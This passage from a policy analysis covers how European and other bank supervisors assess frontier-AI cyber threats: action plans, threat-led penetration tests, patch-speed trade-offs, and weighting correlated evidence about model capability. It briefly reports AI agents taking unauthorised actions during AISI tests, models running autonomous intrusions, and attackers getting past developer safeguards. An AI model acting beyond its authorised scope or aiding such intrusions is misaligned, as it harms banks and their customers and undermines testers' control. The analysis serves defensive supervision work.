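The ECB was still assessing the plans when Buch returned to the subject on 7 December, in a symposium speech in Paris published as the ECB's *The future of money and finance in Europe* (2026). It will share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. It has not published how many plans were good enough or what the weak ones lacked. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), the ECB will next tell banks whether they have met expectations or need to do more.

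Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5, four days after the plans were due and before they had been reviewed. A bank that had assumed only vetted users would have such a model until 2027 already needed to revise its plan.

In the meantime, supervisors had begun to put more weight on recovery. In October the ECB and the Bank of England, fearing serious disruption sooner than they had expected, were pressing banks for better recovery plans. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) attributed this to three people who knew the supervisors' thinking, and reported that a senior executive at a large European bank also worried about major damage within six months. This emphasis suits a supervisor who doubts its own estimate of the attacker's strength, because a bank that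 can rebuild its systems quickly is better off against almost any intruder.

EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reports that ECB president Christine Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats the biggest immediate concern for global finance. Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reports calls in early December for the authorities to move faster, with "quick and dirty" answers and action on poor patching by large technology companies.

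### The ESRB's warning

A bank can meet every expectation in the ECB's letter and still suffer from a failure elsewhere. On 25 June the ESRB, which monitors the whole EU financial system, adopted a formal warning about cyber risks from frontier models. It published the warning on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter.

In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, focus on attacks that hit many firms at once. They argue that AI tools can find and exploit flaws quickly, target infrastructure that many firms share, and take advantage of single points of failure. Disruption that lasts several days or affects several institutions together could spread to the wider financial system and the economy.

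This reasoning gives a supervisor a starting point for setting recovery times without relying on any model. If a disruption of several days can threaten the system, the most important services need to be back well before that. The reasoning also suggests a flaw in having each bank test its targets alone. A bank might restore its systems in a day with help from its software supplier, but the supplier's engineers will be much harder to reach if twenty other banks need them at the same time.

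The ESRB cannot order banks to do anything. The ESAs followed on 31 July with a list of actions for preventing, detecting and managing attacks, and stated that the list created no additional requirements. They had also begun asking the technology suppliers they oversee under DORA about their preparations, and plan to include AI threats in their 2027 examinations of those suppliers.

### How other authorities responded

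Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the BIS, collected responses from 11 jurisdictions. Some of the clearest differences were in how much authorities asked of banks and what they did with their own inspections.

| Authority | What it asked of banks | What it changed in its own work |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | An action plan by 31 October | Postponed a questionnaire |
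| Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and UK Treasury | Action on governance, software flaws, suppliers, access controls and recovery | The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several firms together |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | A review of defences against attacks at machine speed and scale | Began work on a new testing framework |
| Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | A more urgent response, and attention to dependence on foreign AI | Held industry roundtables with the securities regulator |
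| BaFin | Faster patching | Set up a division for short "IT spotlight" inspections |
| Fed and OCC | No formal expectations by the end of May | Paused some cyber examinations |

The British authorities issued their joint statement on 15 May, nearly two months before the ECB's letter, and made many of the same points. In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs, issued more specific guidance. It told firms to expect the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours. The guidance is voluntary, but it is more useful to a bank planning its staffing than a general call for speed.

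The Hong Kong Monetary Authority comes closest to describing a specific attack in its circular, also from June. It told banks to review their defences on the assumption that frontier models allow attacks "of machine scale and speed". The Authority didn't need to measure a model to write this, but a supervisor would struggle to decide whether a bank had met the standard. An attack that takes a minute and one that takes a day are both fast by human standards, and a bank might stop the second but not the first. The new testing framework may eventually settle what the phrase means in practice.

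In a speech in June, APRA warned firms that frontier AI creates a "sovereign access" risk, meaning that a foreign government could cut off a model that a bank depends on. The speech came 12 days after the American directive that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A supervisor who pressed every bank to defend itself with Mythos would therefore expose them all to a single decision by the American government. Banks could reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, even if it is somewhat weaker. APRA also encouraged organisations with early access to share what they had learned with those that had none.

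The Fed and the OCC postponed some examinations in May so that the largest banks could work on their defences, while Germany's BaFin created inspections that take far less time than a full review. Both approaches leave bank staff more time for repairs, because the people who answer an examiner's questions are often the people who fix the systems. BaFin's seems better suited to a threat that changes every few months, because a supervisor that already lacks evidence about the attacker needs to keep collecting evidence about the bank. It may be harder to apply to a bank the size of JPMorgan, where even a narrow inspection can involve hundreds of systems.

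American supervisors have since become more active. According to Anand and colleagues, by October three of them, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI models, whether they used AI agents in their defences, and whether they could control systems that act with growing independence. On 3 December the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller American banks, asked for comments on overhauling its technology examinations.

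Crisanto and colleagues concluded in September that authorities were telling firms to implement existing rules on cyber risk and recovery more urgently, rather than creating special rules for AI-enabled attacks. The main additions concern the AI agents that banks themselves use. They include logs of what an agent does, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop the agent.

The finding fits the letters and statements, but it can make the change sound smaller than it is. A bank that goes from patching once a month to patching within three days may need more staff, automated testing and new contracts with its suppliers, even though the rule requiring prompt patching has not changed. A practical reason for the pattern is that an authority can send a letter within weeks, whereas a new law takes years, and by then the model that prompted it would be obsolete. Anand and colleagues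 reported in October that advances in AI might still call for more formal guidance in some jurisdictions.

### The dispute over access

Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, thought the lack of access was a serious handicap. In an April interview with Becker of Reuters, he said banks knew about the threat, but without the model they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". He urged the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic or Washington.

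Others think banks need the same controls whether or not they have access to Mythos. The British industry group described these controls as largely established practice that firms now need to carry out faster. Adrian and colleagues argued that governance cannot rely only on limiting access to a few tools, and recommended containing break-ins and recovering from them. Neither group opposed giving banks access, but in their view a bank without Mythos can still do plenty of useful work.

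Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal data on up to 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the security firm Gambit Security, note that ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing up networks could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. They also cite Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Many organisations were already failing to fix the flaws they knew about, and a better tool for finding flaws would have given them more to fix.

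American banks had much the same experience with Mythos itself. Noonan and colleagues report that after several weeks of testing, some of the initial panic had given way to a long to-do list.

Theurer's argument is strongest for software that a bank has written itself. If Mythos finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can fix it for everyone, including banks that have never used the model. But nobody outside a bank will scan its private payment software, except perhaps an attacker who has stolen the code. Banks could still scan that software without Mythos. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public six days before the interview, and in XBOW's tests it often matched Mythos at finding flaws when given more time. The ECB told banks to look for weaknesses with the AI tools they already had.

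The claim that the controls are the same either way also has a weakness, because a control that works against one model may not work against the next. AISI's Zero Energy network had much of what the ECB recommends under layered defences, yet GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt. Even allowing for the test's flaws, a supervisor who kept recommending those measures without knowing the result might think they stop an attacker when they only slow one down.

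But anyone could learn this from AISI's published results without running the model. So I think Theurer was right about the banks and only partly right about their supervisors. A bank needs a strong model to search its own code, while a supervisor needs to know how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw and which defences have stopped working, and it can often get that from a good tester. The supervisor has a stronger case for its own access when no tester has published recent results, as with Mythos 5.1, or when it wants to try a defence that nobody else has tested.

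Access to Mythos would also be of little use without staff who know how to use it. Even without the model, a supervisor with five capable testers may well learn more than one that has access but no testers. Becker mentions a survey that found that authorities lag well behind financial firms in adopting AI and lack data on the harms it may cause.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Demanding the shortest possible deadline for installing updates is risky, even when supervisors cannot be sure how fast attackers are, because a bank that skips testing to meet the deadline can cause the outage it is trying to prevent. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks and airlines around the world.

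Suppose that testing an update for a week cuts the chance that it causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and that a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage. Waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.15 percentage points. A week's delay could easily add more risk than that for a server on the open internet with a well-known flaw, but it may add less for a payment system that few other machines can reach. The bank should therefore update the server at once, but test the payment system's update before installing it.

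One deadline for every system would therefore be a mistake. The ECB's annex sensibly puts exposed systems ahead of cloud services and internal ones. The ESAs advise banks that automate patching to decide in advance which systems and updates qualify, and to keep a way to reverse an update that goes wrong. As models improve, waiting becomes riskier and banks should update more systems immediately, so the choice of which systems to update immediately does depend on the attacker's strength.

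Fast patching can also conflict with a supervisor's demand that services stay available. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, argues that banks will have to patch outside their usual maintenance periods and that others should accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security. The association's members would benefit from that leniency, but the point is fair, because a supervisor who penalises every hour of downtime gives banks a reason to delay updates.

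Security work also delays other projects. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that HSBC was pausing all but mandatory changes to its systems so that its technology teams could concentrate on security. If the threat is as serious as supervisors expect, the delay is justified. But a bank that freezes improvements for years because of an exaggerated estimate may be left with the outdated systems that the ECB wants it to replace.

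### Small banks

These costs weigh most on small banks. Having one person watch for intruders at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week. With 40-hour weeks and holidays, that in practice requires at least five people, who would make up 10% of the workforce at a bank with 50 employees but only 0.01% at one with 50,000.

The ECB sent its letter only to the banks it supervises directly, and smaller banks take their instructions from national authorities. The ESAs rejected a single approach for all firms and told them to adapt their measures to their size, complexity and risk, as DORA requires. But Data Governance Signal thinks the good practices that the ECB publishes will probably become a benchmark for banks it does not supervise directly. If those practices come from banks with thousands of technology staff, small banks may be unable to follow them.

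Adapting the rules to a bank's size reduces the cost of complying but does not reduce the threat. When an intrusion took weeks of expert work, a small bank was often not worth attacking. It may be worth attacking when an attempt costs somewhere between a few hundred and several thousand dollars.

Many small banks can meet the standard only by buying protection from a shared supplier. One competent supplier can patch the systems of hundreds of banks faster than the banks could themselves, but a flaw in its software exposes all of them. The ECB has found that outside providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes. A supervisor may achieve more by pressing the supplier than by asking each small bank for a plan.

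Public bodies could also help firms find and fix flaws. Theurer suggested in April that firms without access to the technology might come to depend on state help. An American executive order has since created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the discovery, checking and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also gives eligible operators, including banks, wider access to government security tools. A small bank could benefit without running a frontier model, provided it has somebody free to install the fixes.

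## Testing a firm's defences without the real attacker

Supervisors were arranging simulated attacks on banks' defences long before Mythos. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked ten years of CBEST, the British programme for such tests. The ECB published a European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and DORA now requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing. However, testers can imitate an attacker only if someone knows what that attacker can do.

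### The steps of a threat-led penetration test

The binding rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely follows the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

A test begins when the authority, which is the ECB for the largest euro-area banks, notifies the bank. The bank has three months to send a project plan and six to settle the scope. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would watch more closely. The control team lists the functions whose failure would seriously harm the bank, usually no more than ten. For each system that supports these functions, it sets at least one target, called a flag, for the testers to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment record.

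An outside intelligence firm then spends four to six weeks finding out who might attack this bank, how they work, and what they could learn about the bank without breaking in. The firm looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three, which together must cover a loss of service, corrupted data and stolen data.

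The testers take two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan, then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. They can send fake emails, exploit software flaws or, with the bank's consent, enter a building to plant a device. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, so they can go on to the next stage. Because they are not allowed to deliberately interrupt a critical function, they can show that they could have wiped the payment system, but not whether the bank would have recovered.

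After the attack, the control team tells the security staff what happened. The testers report within four weeks, and the security staff write their own account of what they noticed. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and security staff go through it step by step and work together on ideas that the testers had no time to try. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan, which gives the cause of each weakness, who will fix it and by when. The authority certifies only that the test followed the rules, and does not give the bank a pass or fail.

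A bank that uses all six months to prepare will take 14 or 15 months from the notification to the repair plan, plus the time the authority needs to read the reports. Tests are normally three years apart.

British tests work in much the same way. According to the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), testers have to simulate attackers identified by intelligence experts. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the testers' tactics succeeded 469 times, or about 36 times per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. Almost any attacker could use them, so a test that finds them is worthwhile even if the simulated attacker is unlike the real one.

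### Profiling an attacker nobody has observed

The intelligence firm bases its profile mainly on past attacks. The ECB wants scenarios that are "realistic rather than theoretically possible", which makes sense when the attackers are criminals who reuse their methods. But a new model that only selected organisations can use has no record of use in attacks, and the intelligence firm may have no more access to it than the supervisor does.

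Even data on attackers who use older models go out of date quickly. Crisanto and colleagues describe a study in which Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second. A profile based on the average attacker over that year would therefore have understated the threat by the end of it.

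Anthropic sorted the attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques that the Bank of England also uses for CBEST. The catalogue covers individual techniques but not yet a model that chooses its own targets or runs a whole attack. An intelligence firm could therefore describe every technique correctly and still leave out the autonomy that makes such an attacker dangerous.

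The Commission allows one scenario based on a threat that does not exist yet. A bank worried about Mythos could use it to imagine an intruder who finds new flaws within hours. But the other scenarios must reflect known threats, and a small team of human testers, who cannot work as fast as Mythos, has to play the intruder.

The schedule adds to the problem. If an intelligence firm had finished its profile in mid-March 2026, the testers would have attacked from early April until about the end of June. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the first days of that period and released Mythos 5 before it ended. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years before the next test. That is too far ahead to trust the trend, but a good result from three years ago is still poor evidence about attackers today.

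### Human testers with the models they can get

Giving the testers the best AI models they can obtain would improve the test. A skilled person can choose worthwhile targets and help the model when it gets stuck, while the model can search far more code than a person could. Together they may still be weaker than Mythos, but they should imitate it better than people working alone.

The Commission sets requirements for outside testers' experience, references and insurance. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. None of these requirements covers AI tools, so two banks could both comply even if only one hired testers with a frontier model. A supervisor who wants to compare the banks should at least ask which model and harness the testers used, and how much computing power.

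Testers who run an open-weight model on the bank's own machines avoid a developer's filters and keep the bank's weaknesses private, but the model is a weaker imitation of the real attacker.

Letting an AI agent attack a bank's live systems is also risky. The Commission forbids testers to attack systems outside the agreed scope, and AISI's agents have already taken unauthorised actions during tests. A bank could let the agent attack a copy of its systems and have a person repeat the successful steps on the real ones. But no security staff watch the copy, so the agent's test would not show how they, or any AI the bank uses for defence, would respond. AI can speed up that response. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

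The large American banks' searches of their own systems with Mythos show where an intruder could get in, but not whether anyone would notice. Hong Kong's planned testing framework is meant to improve how banks respond to and recover from attacks.

### Starting inside the network

A bank can plan from the start to give the testers a leg-up in the form of an ordinary employee's account, on the assumption that an intruder has already got that far. Nobody then has to guess whether Mythos could get through the outer defences, which is probably the hardest thing to judge without the model.

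The attacker's skill still matters after a leg-up. The ECB advises against leg-ups that switch off security controls or hand testers the flags they are meant to capture, so testers have to get past the bank's monitoring themselves. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, interfering with security tools was the most common use of AI. Testers who are worse than Mythos at evading the bank's monitoring will make it look better than it is.

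Timing the defenders separately from the attackers makes the result more useful. Suppose the testers need four days to reach the payment system, but the security staff notice them after six hours and shut them out four hours later. The bank has stopped this attack, but it has also learned that an intruder who is equally easy to notice and reaches the payment system in under ten hours would succeed.

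The supervisor can compare those ten hours with the time any later model takes, which would be impossible if the test had recorded only that the testers failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network took a little over five hours. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and a faster intruder may set off more alarms.

### Assuming that an unknown flaw has been exploited

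In her letter to banks in July, Buch suggested exercises in which attackers have got into many systems through flaws that nobody knew about. The organiser can invent the flaw, for example by announcing that intruders have been using every remote-access device of a certain brand for a week and that the manufacturer has no fix. The bank's staff then have to decide what to disconnect, how to keep working without it and which systems they can still trust. They may discover that nobody on duty at night has the authority to disconnect anything.

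In a discussion, people can promise things they could not do. A manager can say that the bank would isolate a network within ten minutes, so the organiser should have staff actually isolate one, if they can do so safely. The organiser also decides how bad the imaginary flaw is, so a bank that runs its own exercise may choose one it knows it can handle.

Some failures appear only when several firms take part in a test, because testing a single bank doesn't show how other firms would respond to an attack on it. In Britain's 2024 cyber stress test, firms that provide or use wholesale financial services modelled attacks on the settlement of transactions. A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) notes that the scenarios included suspected attacks as well as confirmed ones. A firm that only suspects an attack on a counterpart has to choose between cutting it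 off, perhaps needlessly, and risking a connection to an intruder.

### The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test

The ECB's 2024 stress test assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that a cyberattack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems, so the ECB didn't need to know how good the attacker was. In *Enhancing banks’ resilience against cyber threats*, Tuominen (2024) explained on behalf of the ECB's Supervisory Board that the ECB tested how banks would cope with a successful attack because preventing every attack is extremely difficult.

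All 109 banks in the exercise answered a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. KPMG's *Latest developments in cyber security* (2024) puts the work at hundreds of hours for a typical bank, which had to answer 395 questions. The ECB chose 28 of them for a tougher version, in which they had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems, prove that it had worked and receive supervisors on site.

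The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to plan for a wide enough range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, and properly assess their dependence on technology suppliers and the losses an attack could cause. Insurance Journal's *ECB’s Cyber Security Test Shows ‘Room for Improvement’ for Banks* (2024) put the ability to keep the business running after a hack first among the weaknesses. The ECB published few details to avoid helping hackers, according to teiss' *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks*. The ECB did not disclose how quickly the 28 banks restored their systems. KPMG, which advises banks, had the impression that some could not recover as fast as their own plans required.

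The recovery tests were the strongest part of the exercise, but they were easier than a real attack. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ECB shared a draft of the method and an outline of the scenario in July 2023, six months before the start. The ECB also did not pick the 28 banks at random. It included all the euro-area banks that regulators class as globally important, so the results are weak evidence about the other 81 banks, which mostly assessed themselves. The banks tested had to recover by restoring backups, which would have been harder if an intruder had quietly corrupted the backups too.

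The test may have led banks to invest more in cybersecurity before it began. Abidi and colleagues estimated how much each bank would normally spend on cybersecurity, given its risks and finances. They used the term "laggards" for the half that spent least relative to that estimate in 2020 and 2021. After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, investment rose by about 45% on average across all banks, and by 81% more among laggards than among the rest. The effect was concentrated among laggards that later received the most intensive follow-up. The test carried no automatic capital penalty and the ECB named no bank, so the study attributes the rise to the prospect of close scrutiny.

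That explanation is plausible, but DORA is a strong alternative. The EU had adopted it three months before the announcement, and laggards probably had the most work to do to comply. The intensity of follow-up doesn't show which explanation is right, because supervisors presumably pursued the banks with the worst problems, which had the most to fix anyway. Banks that had spent unusually little for two years might also have caught up without any pressure. The study found no sign of this before the announcement, but it had only a few years of data and left out 2022.

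Higher spending doesn't prove better security either. Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, reporting that the number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by about 41% across the sector. Lagging banks also reported fewer significant incidents, but they may have become less willing to report them.

### What a failed attack proves

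If testers using a public model reach a bank's payment system, the bank has a serious problem, because criminals can use the same model. A stronger attacker could probably get in too. If the testers fail, the bank has shown only that it can stop those testers. Their result is a lower bound on what an attacker could do, so Mythos might still succeed.

A few failures prove little even about attackers who are no better than the testers. Suppose an attack has the same chance *p* of success on every try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when

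*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Ten failures therefore still allow a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. (The usual two-sided interval runs up to 31%, because it leaves only 2.5% above the upper limit.) More tests narrow the range slowly:

| Failed tries, with no successes | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

A threat-led test may include only three scenarios, and because they differ, they do not count as three tries of the same attack.

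A real attacker can try more often than the testers. If an attack works 3% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%.

Testers who made ten tries would miss the same attack 74% of the time. A bank could easily pass the test and then be breached by an equally skilled attacker who made more tries. Estimates of the cost of one try with Mythos Preview range from about $425 to $10,000, so 50 tries would cost between about $21,000 and $500,000.

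Repeated tries at one bank are rarely independent, though. If the attack needs a flaw that 3% of banks have, an intruder who fails at a bank without the flaw will keep failing there. But if the intruder tries 50 different banks and the flaw is scattered among them at random, the chance of finding at least one vulnerable bank is again 78%. For the 113 banks that the ECB supervised in 2024, it would be 97%. A supervisor of many banks therefore has more reason to worry about this calculation than any single bank does.

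A successful test attack on a bank can also mislead, because a stronger attacker may not be better at everything. Mythos Preview exploited more of ExploitGym's flaws overall than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 exploited more of the Linux flaws. If testers get into a bank by using GPT-5.5 to exploit a Linux flaw, or by carrying a device into the building, the bank should fix the weakness, but the supervisor should not count the break-in as evidence that Mythos could do the same.

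Skilled testers may also take the easiest route every time. The most common scenarios in the Bank of England's 2025 tests involved suppliers, deceived staff and malicious insiders. Testers who can always get in by tricking an employee have little reason to spend weeks looking for new software flaws, which is what Mythos does best. A supervisor could ask for one scenario in which testers may use only software flaws.

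### Measures that need no attacker

A supervisor can also measure how quickly a bank patches its software, how many of its systems face the internet and how long it takes to restore a service. These measurements don't require an attacker, and the supervisor can track them between tests. Patching speed has become especially relevant, because Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon data in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials, previously the most common route, in 13%.

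But banks can improve these figures without becoming safer. Suppose a bank has 100 servers, updates 95 of them in two days and takes 90 days to update the other five. Its average is only 6.4 days, even though an attacker could use those five servers for three months. If the bank never updates the five and reports only completed updates, its average falls to two days.

| Measure | How a bank could flatter it | A figure that is harder to flatter |
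|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | Start the clock late, rate flaws as minor or leave out unfinished updates | Days from the release of the fix until the last affected system has it |
| Exposed systems | Leave out forgotten systems and those that suppliers run | Systems found in an outside scan, compared with the bank's own list |
| Time to restore | Rehearse with an easy system, or stop the clock when the servers restart | Time until customers can make correct payments, using a system the supervisor picked |

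Even an accurate figure leaves out some risks. A bank can reduce its number of exposed systems by putting them all behind one gateway, but a flaw in that gateway could then expose them all. Recovery times depend least on the attacker, but only if the drill assumes enough damage.

Supervisors should be wary of targets that banks set for themselves. A bank that aims to recover in 24 hours and takes 20 meets its target, while one that aims for four hours and takes six misses its target despite recovering 14 hours sooner. Self-assessments have the same weakness. In the 2025 CBEST tests, firms rated how well they gather and use information about threats, and their scores beat their targets in every area. The testers still found unpatched systems and badly stored passwords. Threat intelligence is separate from patching and password storage, but a supervisor who saw only the scores would have had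 little reason to worry.

Counting completed repairs can also mislead. The Bank of England advises firms to check that a fix reduces the risk. TIBER-EU testers log everything they do, so a bank could repeat the steps that worked soon after the repair instead of waiting three years for the next test. This would show whether the repair had closed that route, but Mythos might find another even if it had.

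## Combining flawed evidence into a decision

A supervisor that knows a bank's weaknesses still has to decide how much the bank should spend on fixing them, which depends partly on how strong the attacker is. A supervisor without access to Mythos has four sources of evidence about the attacker's strength. Each tends to err in a particular direction, and each has something in common with the others.

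| Source | Likely direction of error | What would reveal the error | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight stand-in | Makes the hidden model look too weak, above all in long attacks | The same tests on the hidden model, once someone can run them | Public tests, and sometimes training data copied from the hidden model's answers |
| Developer's report | Overstates ability, and understates how easily people get past the safeguards | Results the developer left out, victims' records, and reruns by an outsider | Its figures, which testers and commentators often repeat |
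| Intermediary's findings | Understate ability because time is short, and slightly favour the developer | The name of the checkpoint, the logs, a list of redactions, and a second tester | The developer's checkpoint, settings and terms of access |
| Delayed access | Makes today's attacker look too weak | Release dates and published scores of newer models | The developer's settings, and often tests that earlier testers designed |

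Most of these errors make the attacker look weaker than it is, so averaging the four sources would not cancel them. The supervisor should correct each source for its bias, as far as it can, before combining them.

Flaws that the sources share are harder to correct for, because they don't show in any single report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers control the terms of outside evaluation. Anthropic could therefore give every tester the same early checkpoint, in which case all their scores would be too low and the testers would agree with each other.

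### When agreement counts for little

Suppose Anthropic, a government institute and a security firm all report that a model can take over a company's network. If all three ran the same checkpoint on the same simulated network, and that network was unusually easy, all three would be wrong for the same reason. If the security firm only repeated Anthropic's figures, its report adds no evidence.

Some of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview overlaps in this way. Epoch AI built its index of cyber ability from about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's hacking challenges and cyber ranges, a test Anthropic created, and scores OpenAI published in its system cards. The index is a useful summary, but a supervisor that has already counted AISI's and Anthropic's results should not count it as a third, separate confirmation.

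Joint tests can also look like more evidence than they are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes an international exercise on AI agents to which Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing. Because the tests ran on the lead participant's platform and Kenya did not set the scoring, its contribution made the exercise broader but did not produce a second measurement.

Statisticians have worked out how much overlapping sources are worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally precise sources, whose errors all have correlation *ρ* with each other, are worth

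*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

The discount is a little larger for reports that only answer yes or no. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculated it for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as about 1.7 independent reports if their correlation is 0.3, and about 1.3 if it is 0.6. Nobody has measured the correlation between reports on Mythos, and Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to it. A supervisor should therefore try several values for the correlation and see whether its decision changes.

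American intelligence made this mistake about Iraq before the 2003 war. Nearly all its information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the CIA had no access to him. German intelligence questioned him and passed his claims to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports without trying to check whether he was telling the truth. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the official American inquiry, noted that frequent reports on one topic give "an impression of confirming evidence" even when they all come from one source.

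A supervisor can end up counting its own opinion as evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) summarises older work on networks in which a person's estimate circulates and comes back to them as part of someone else's estimate. The ECB told banks in July to prepare for much faster attacks, so if the banks' action plans now assume such attacks, that is little evidence that the ECB was right.

The practical defence against overlap between reports is to record where each one came from. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) recommends this over using complicated mathematics to correct for the overlap. For each report on a model, the supervisor would note who ran the test, on which checkpoint, with which tasks and with whose data. The record also helps when a source withdraws something. The WMD Commission found that American agencies had no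 uniform rule for recalling reports from a discredited source, and information from a known fabricator got into the main pre-war assessment. When Anthropic lowered three of its dashboard totals in November, a supervisor with good records could have found every estimate that relied on them.

Such a record can also explain disagreements. If one report makes an ability seem six times as likely and another makes it seem six times less likely, multiplying them together leaves the supervisor's estimate unchanged. That is right if both reports are about the same thing, but often they aren't. For example, a supervisor assessing the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners should have set aside results from the weaker early checkpoint instead of averaging them in.

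### How other professions grade sources

NATO's intelligence system rates the reliability of each source with a letter and the credibility of each piece of information with a number. Separate ratings also suit claims about AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how strong Mythos looks, but outsiders can check some of its claims, such as the HAWK attack. AISI has less to gain, but its April evaluation covers a checkpoint that was already out of date in May.

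*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to describe what affects a source's quality, including its access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. They must also separate facts from assumptions and name the developments that would change their judgement. A supervisor could do the same by writing in July that it assumed attackers had nothing better than Kimi K3, and that it would revise its deadlines if a stronger open-weight model appeared.

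Auditors also rank evidence by reliability. In *Most reliable audit evidence*, a discussion on a site for accountancy students, a tutor quotes the international auditing standard ISA 500, which treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, or if the auditor observed it directly rather than inferred it. By these criteria, a supervisor's own test of an open-weight model would be more reliable than Anthropic's report on Mythos. But the test is of a different model, so the supervisor has to grade relevance as well as reliability.

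Some proposals for auditing AI base the grade partly on how much access the evaluator had. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the lowest of four ratings means the evaluator lacked adequate access, and the whole system gets that rating if any stage of the assessment does. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and can catch a developer's honest mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch deliberate deception. The two highest levels aim to catch deception as well. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI was shorter than an audit at even the lowest level would normally be.

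An assessor who doesn't have to issue a certificate can reasonably refuse to rate a system without adequate access. A bank supervisor has to act anyway, so when its access is poor, it should still make an estimate but treat it as less certain.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a correct finding about one system can mislead if people apply it to the whole company. A developer may have stronger internal models, or change the tools and filters around a model that auditors have tested. An accurate report from ENISA on Mythos 5 could likewise mislead banks about Mythos 5.1.

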